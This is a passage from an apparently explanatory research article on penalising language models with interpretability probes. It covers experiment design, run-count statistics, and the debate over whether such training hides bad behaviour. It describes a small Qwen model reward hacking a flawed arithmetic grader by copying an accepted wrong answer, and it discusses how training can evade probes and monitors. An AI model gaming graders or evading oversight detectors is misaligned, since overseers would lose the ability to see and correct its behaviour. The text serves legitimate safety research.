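With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a model with 6% of its answers flagged has a true violation rate of about 1.2%. Most flags are false alarms, so a small difference between two such models may mean nothing. The judge should also miss different kinds of violations than the probe does. In the toxicity experiment, one text classifier both labelled the examples for the probes and judged the final answers, so any abuse it missed would have counted as a success. Asking people to check a sample of the answers would reveal some of these cases.

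The developer next tests the training, held-out and refitted probes. If the constraint works, the finished model may produce too few violations to test them on. The developer can then have the model read confirmed violations that other models wrote, and apply the probes to its activations. This test is imperfect because a model may represent a lie differently when reading it than when telling it. Refitted probes need extra checks because they can learn to detect something other than violations. The developer can keep all answers to the same prompt in either the fitting set or the test set, so that a probe cannot score well by memorising prompts. Fitting the probe again on randomly shuffled labels shows how well it can score when there is nothing to learn.

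Capability measurements have to include tests of narrow skills as well as broad benchmarks, and the natural comparison is with a model that gave up the behaviour. Studies also need to report the number of training steps, the number of sampled answers, the learning rate and the weight of the penalty, because a claim that a constraint lasted 1,000 steps means little without the other three.

The combinations of behaviour and probe results then have these likely explanations:

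| Violations | Training probe | Held-out probes | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Works | Work | Works | Training removed the behaviour and kept it readable |
| Rare | Fails | Work or fail | Works | Training removed the behaviour but damaged the probe, which may miss a relapse |
| Common | Works | Work | Works | The penalty was too weak |
| Common | Fails | Work | Works | Training evaded one particular probe |
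| Common | Fails | Fail | Works | The representation moved to a place where a new linear probe finds it |
| Common | Fails | Fail | Fails | Linear probes no longer detect the behaviour, though a nonlinear one may |

A probe "works" here if it still separates confirmed violations from acceptable answers. A probe that seldom fires during normal use may be working or failing. The probe used in training does not fire if training removed the behaviour, and by definition it also does not fire if training escaped the constraint. The lack of firing therefore makes a weak penalty less likely but does not change the odds of removal versus escape.

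A held-out probe can change those odds. Suppose it detects 60% of escapes and gives a negative result after nearly every real removal. A negative result then multiplies the odds of removal by about 1/0.4, or 2.5. If removal and escape seemed equally likely before, the chance of removal is now about 71%. A negative result from a second held-out probe with the same detection rate and independent errors would raise it to about 86%, but a probe that misses the same escapes as the first would add nothing.

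### Is the probe better than reading the answer?

A small experiment with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model shows that a probe that works may still be unnecessary. The model did arithmetic under reinforcement learning, with a grader deliberately built to accept one particular wrong answer. The prompt presented that answer as an earlier attempt. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the number.

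A linear probe on the activations detected the copying with an AUC of 0.998. But a simple program that compared the answer with the number in the prompt detected it perfectly, and looking only at the size of the answer gave an AUC of 0.98. Before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe did little better than guessing. When the grader required visible working in a further test, the model learned to calculate honestly rather than disguise the copied answer with fake steps, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. Both results come from single runs of a very small model.

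Any test of a probe constraint should therefore include a version where the penalty comes from a detector that reads only the text. If the two versions do equally well, the developer has no reason to risk the probe by training against it. In the toxicity experiment, preference training with the text classifier reduced toxicity slightly more than training with one probe. Probes are more useful where the text gives little evidence of a violation, as with a lie about information that only the model has, but confirmed violations are also hardest to collect in those cases.

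### Crossing the factors

Most experiments on constraints change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change made the difference. A factorial experiment tests every combination of the factors. Maharramov's study, for example, sorted antibiotics by whether they attack one target or two and whether they make the bacterial membrane leak. Resistance evolved readily to drugs with two targets inside the cell and to drugs that attack only the membrane. It stayed much lower for the three drugs that damage the membrane and also attack a second target. Comparing those three only with ordinary single-target drugs would have suggested that having two targets is enough to limit resistance.

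The result is limited because only three drugs had both properties, and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* evolved some resistance to two of them. Yet Martins, Judák and colleagues (2025), in *Antibiotic candidates for Gram-positive bacterial infections induce multidrug resistance*, found that *Staphylococcus aureus* readily evolved resistance to all the antibiotic candidates except one of those two, SCH79797. A constraint that holds in one family of models might likewise fail in another, so the experiment needs more than one starting model.

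A factorial test of training constraints could cross these factors:

- One constraint, three constraints whose errors overlap little, or three whose errors overlap a lot.
- A penalty in the loss or a penalty in the reward.
- An acceptable way to do well on the task, or none.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. With 20 seeds each, the experiment needs 240 runs per starting model, plus 40 without any constraint. Every run contributes to several comparisons. For example, comparing the 120 runs with an acceptable route to the 120 without one measures the effect of that route.

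The overlap between detectors' errors needs to be measured both before training and on models that have escaped one detector. Maharramov made the equivalent of the second measurement on 12 bacterial populations that had become resistant to polymyxin B. They also resisted two closely related drugs. Of the three drugs with both properties, all 12 populations remained fully susceptible to SCH79797 and one other, while seven were somewhat less susceptible to the third.

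Two differences could confound the comparison between loss and reward. The same penalty weight exerts different pressure in each, so comparing their escape times directly means little. It is better to divide the escape time under three constraints by the escape time under one, separately for loss and reward, and compare the two ratios. The rule for combining the three scores also differs, because only the reward can use an all-or-nothing penalty. Another 80 reward runs that average the scores would show whether the combining rule or the missing gradient explains the result.

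### What the predictions look like on a graph

Each prediction implies a curve, and the developer should write it down before the runs begin.

| Prediction | Expected curve | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent constraints multiply the difficulty | Under an all-or-nothing reward penalty, each extra constraint multiplies the time to escape | Three constraints with little overlap last no more than three times as long as one, or no longer than three with high overlap |
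| A distant escape takes longer | Time to escape rises with a distance fixed in advance | Near and distant escapes take equally long |
| Escape is rarer when it reduces capability | The odds of escape fall as its cost c rises above d, the cost of giving up the behaviour | The odds stay level, or further training restores capability while the probe still fails |
| An acceptable route reduces escape | Fewer runs escape when the route is open | The same share of runs escapes either way |

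Suppose training escapes one constraint after about 100 steps. By the earlier calculations, three constraints should also last about 100 steps if the loss adds their penalties, and about 300 if it averages them. If each new constraint multiplies the time by ten, three should last 10,000 steps. These predictions differ enough that a test with three constraints could distinguish them.

For a penalty in the reward, distance can mean how rare the escape is among the starting model's answers. An escape that is ten times rarer should take about ten times as long to find. If it takes hardly any longer, training is probably reaching it through partial escapes. Estimating the rarity takes many samples, since finding no escape in 10,000 answers shows only that the rate is below about 0.03%. For a penalty in the loss, distance can mean how far the activations must move, and the time to escape should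 rise roughly in proportion to that distance. A much steeper rise would make training look more like HIV than the mathematics of gradient descent suggests.

If training uses a KL penalty of weight β and runs to completion, the third curve should show the logarithm of the odds of escape falling linearly, with slope −1/β, as c − d grows. This follows from the formula for the optimal probabilities under that penalty. At β = 0.1, each additional 0.23 points of reward lost by escaping should cut the odds of escape tenfold.

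### How many runs are enough?

Suppose that a constraint survives all of n runs. If the true chance of escape per run is p, the probability of seeing no escapes is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that still has a 5% chance of producing this result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A developer who sees no escapes in 20 runs can conclude with 95% confidence only that training would escape in fewer than about 14% of runs. This upper limit is 63% with three runs and 45% with five, and many published comparisons use five or fewer. Lowering it below 5% takes 59 runs without an escape, and below 1% takes 299.

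*6-methylflavone exerts selective antimycobacterial activity with membrane energetics disruption* shows how little data a claim of low resistance can rest on. Over five cycles of exposure in triplicate experiments, resistance to a new compound rose twofold, while resistance to amikacin, an established drug, rose 128-fold. The comparison tells us about the average speed of evolution, but three cultures can easily miss a jackpot.

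The length of the runs also matters. Twenty runs of 1,000 steps without an escape add up to 20,000 steps, so if the risk per step is constant, it is probably below 3/20,000. At that upper limit, a run of 10,000 steps would still have a 78% chance of escaping. The chance may be even higher, because the risk per step can grow as training moves closer to an escape.

Twenty runs per setting, rather than hundreds, can be enough to test whether several constraints multiply the difficulty of escape, if the training length is one at which a single constraint fails about half the time. If the failure probabilities of three constraints multiply, all three should fail in 12.5% of runs. If their errors overlap completely, all three should fail in 50%. The chance of seeing at most five escapes in 20 runs is 97% in the first case and 2% in the second. If one answer has to evade all three detectors at once,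 as in the earlier sampling example, independent constraints should do even better, and there may be no escapes. If a single constraint failed in only 5% of runs, 20 runs would often show no escapes whether the errors overlapped or not.

Different seeds of the same model share its pretraining, so they resemble separate cultures of one strain. Results from several seeds therefore can't show how a different model would respond. For this reason, Maharramov used two strains from each of four species, and the species differed considerably in how much resistance they evolved.

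### Should interpretability stay out of training?

All these measurements need at least one detector that training hasn't affected. This requirement is central to the argument critics make against training on internal representations. A developer who trains only on a model's answers can still check its written reasoning and its activations, but one who trains on the activations has no deeper level left to check. If the bad behaviour then seems to disappear, it may still be there in a form the developer can't read.

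Goodfire replies that developers can train with one set of tools and test with another. Training tools have to be fast because they run at every step. A test before release happens only once, so it can use much slower methods, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations, or AI agents that investigate a model for a long time. But Goodfire concedes that this solution is still hypothetical, and that the most successful tools rely on the same assumption about how networks represent things, which limits how different they can be. Two tools that rely on the same assumption could miss the same problems.

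Some interpretability researchers outside the company add that all training optimises an imperfect measure, and that nobody has shown internal measures to be worse than others. They also doubt that interpretability is ready to serve as the final test, since no lie detector is reliable enough yet. Critics answer that this misplaces the burden of proof, because developers will adopt any useful method until someone proves that it hides bad behaviour, and that proof requires a detector that still works.

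The two sides also disagree about penalties in the reward. Supporters find them less worrying because no gradient runs through the probe. Some critics find them more worrying because they think gradients would mostly break the one probe they pass through, while reinforcement learning might teach the model to avoid many probes at once. The factorial experiment would test this by comparing the held-out probes after both kinds of training. In Fel and colleagues' number problems, the probe survived much better when no gradient ran through it, which favours the supporters, but the model there had an easy honest solution.

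Developers' years of experience with reward models give some support for using probes in rewards, but less than it seems. A typical reward model is a language model with a linear layer on its final activations, which is almost the same thing as a probe. However, it usually processes the text with its own weights, much as a probe on a frozen copy would, so the model in training can't lower the score by changing its own activations.

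People who support this research disagree about whether to refit the probe during training. Opponents of refitting worry that it penalizes the model for being readable by any probe of that kind, whereas training against one fixed probe usually leaves the behaviour readable by a new one. Others reply that a model that has moved its representation once and remained readable will probably do so again, so each refit carries the same risk as the one before.

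The risk from each refit may be small, but the risks add up. If every refit has a 2% chance of pushing the behaviour into a form that linear probes can't read, 50 refits have a 64% chance of doing so at least once. People refit because it makes the constraint more effective, but Fel and colleagues found that very frequent refitting can leave an unwanted feature readable only by a nonlinear probe. An experiment that compares refitting intervals should therefore test every finished model with a nonlinear probe, because this kind of escape could look like removal on a linear one.
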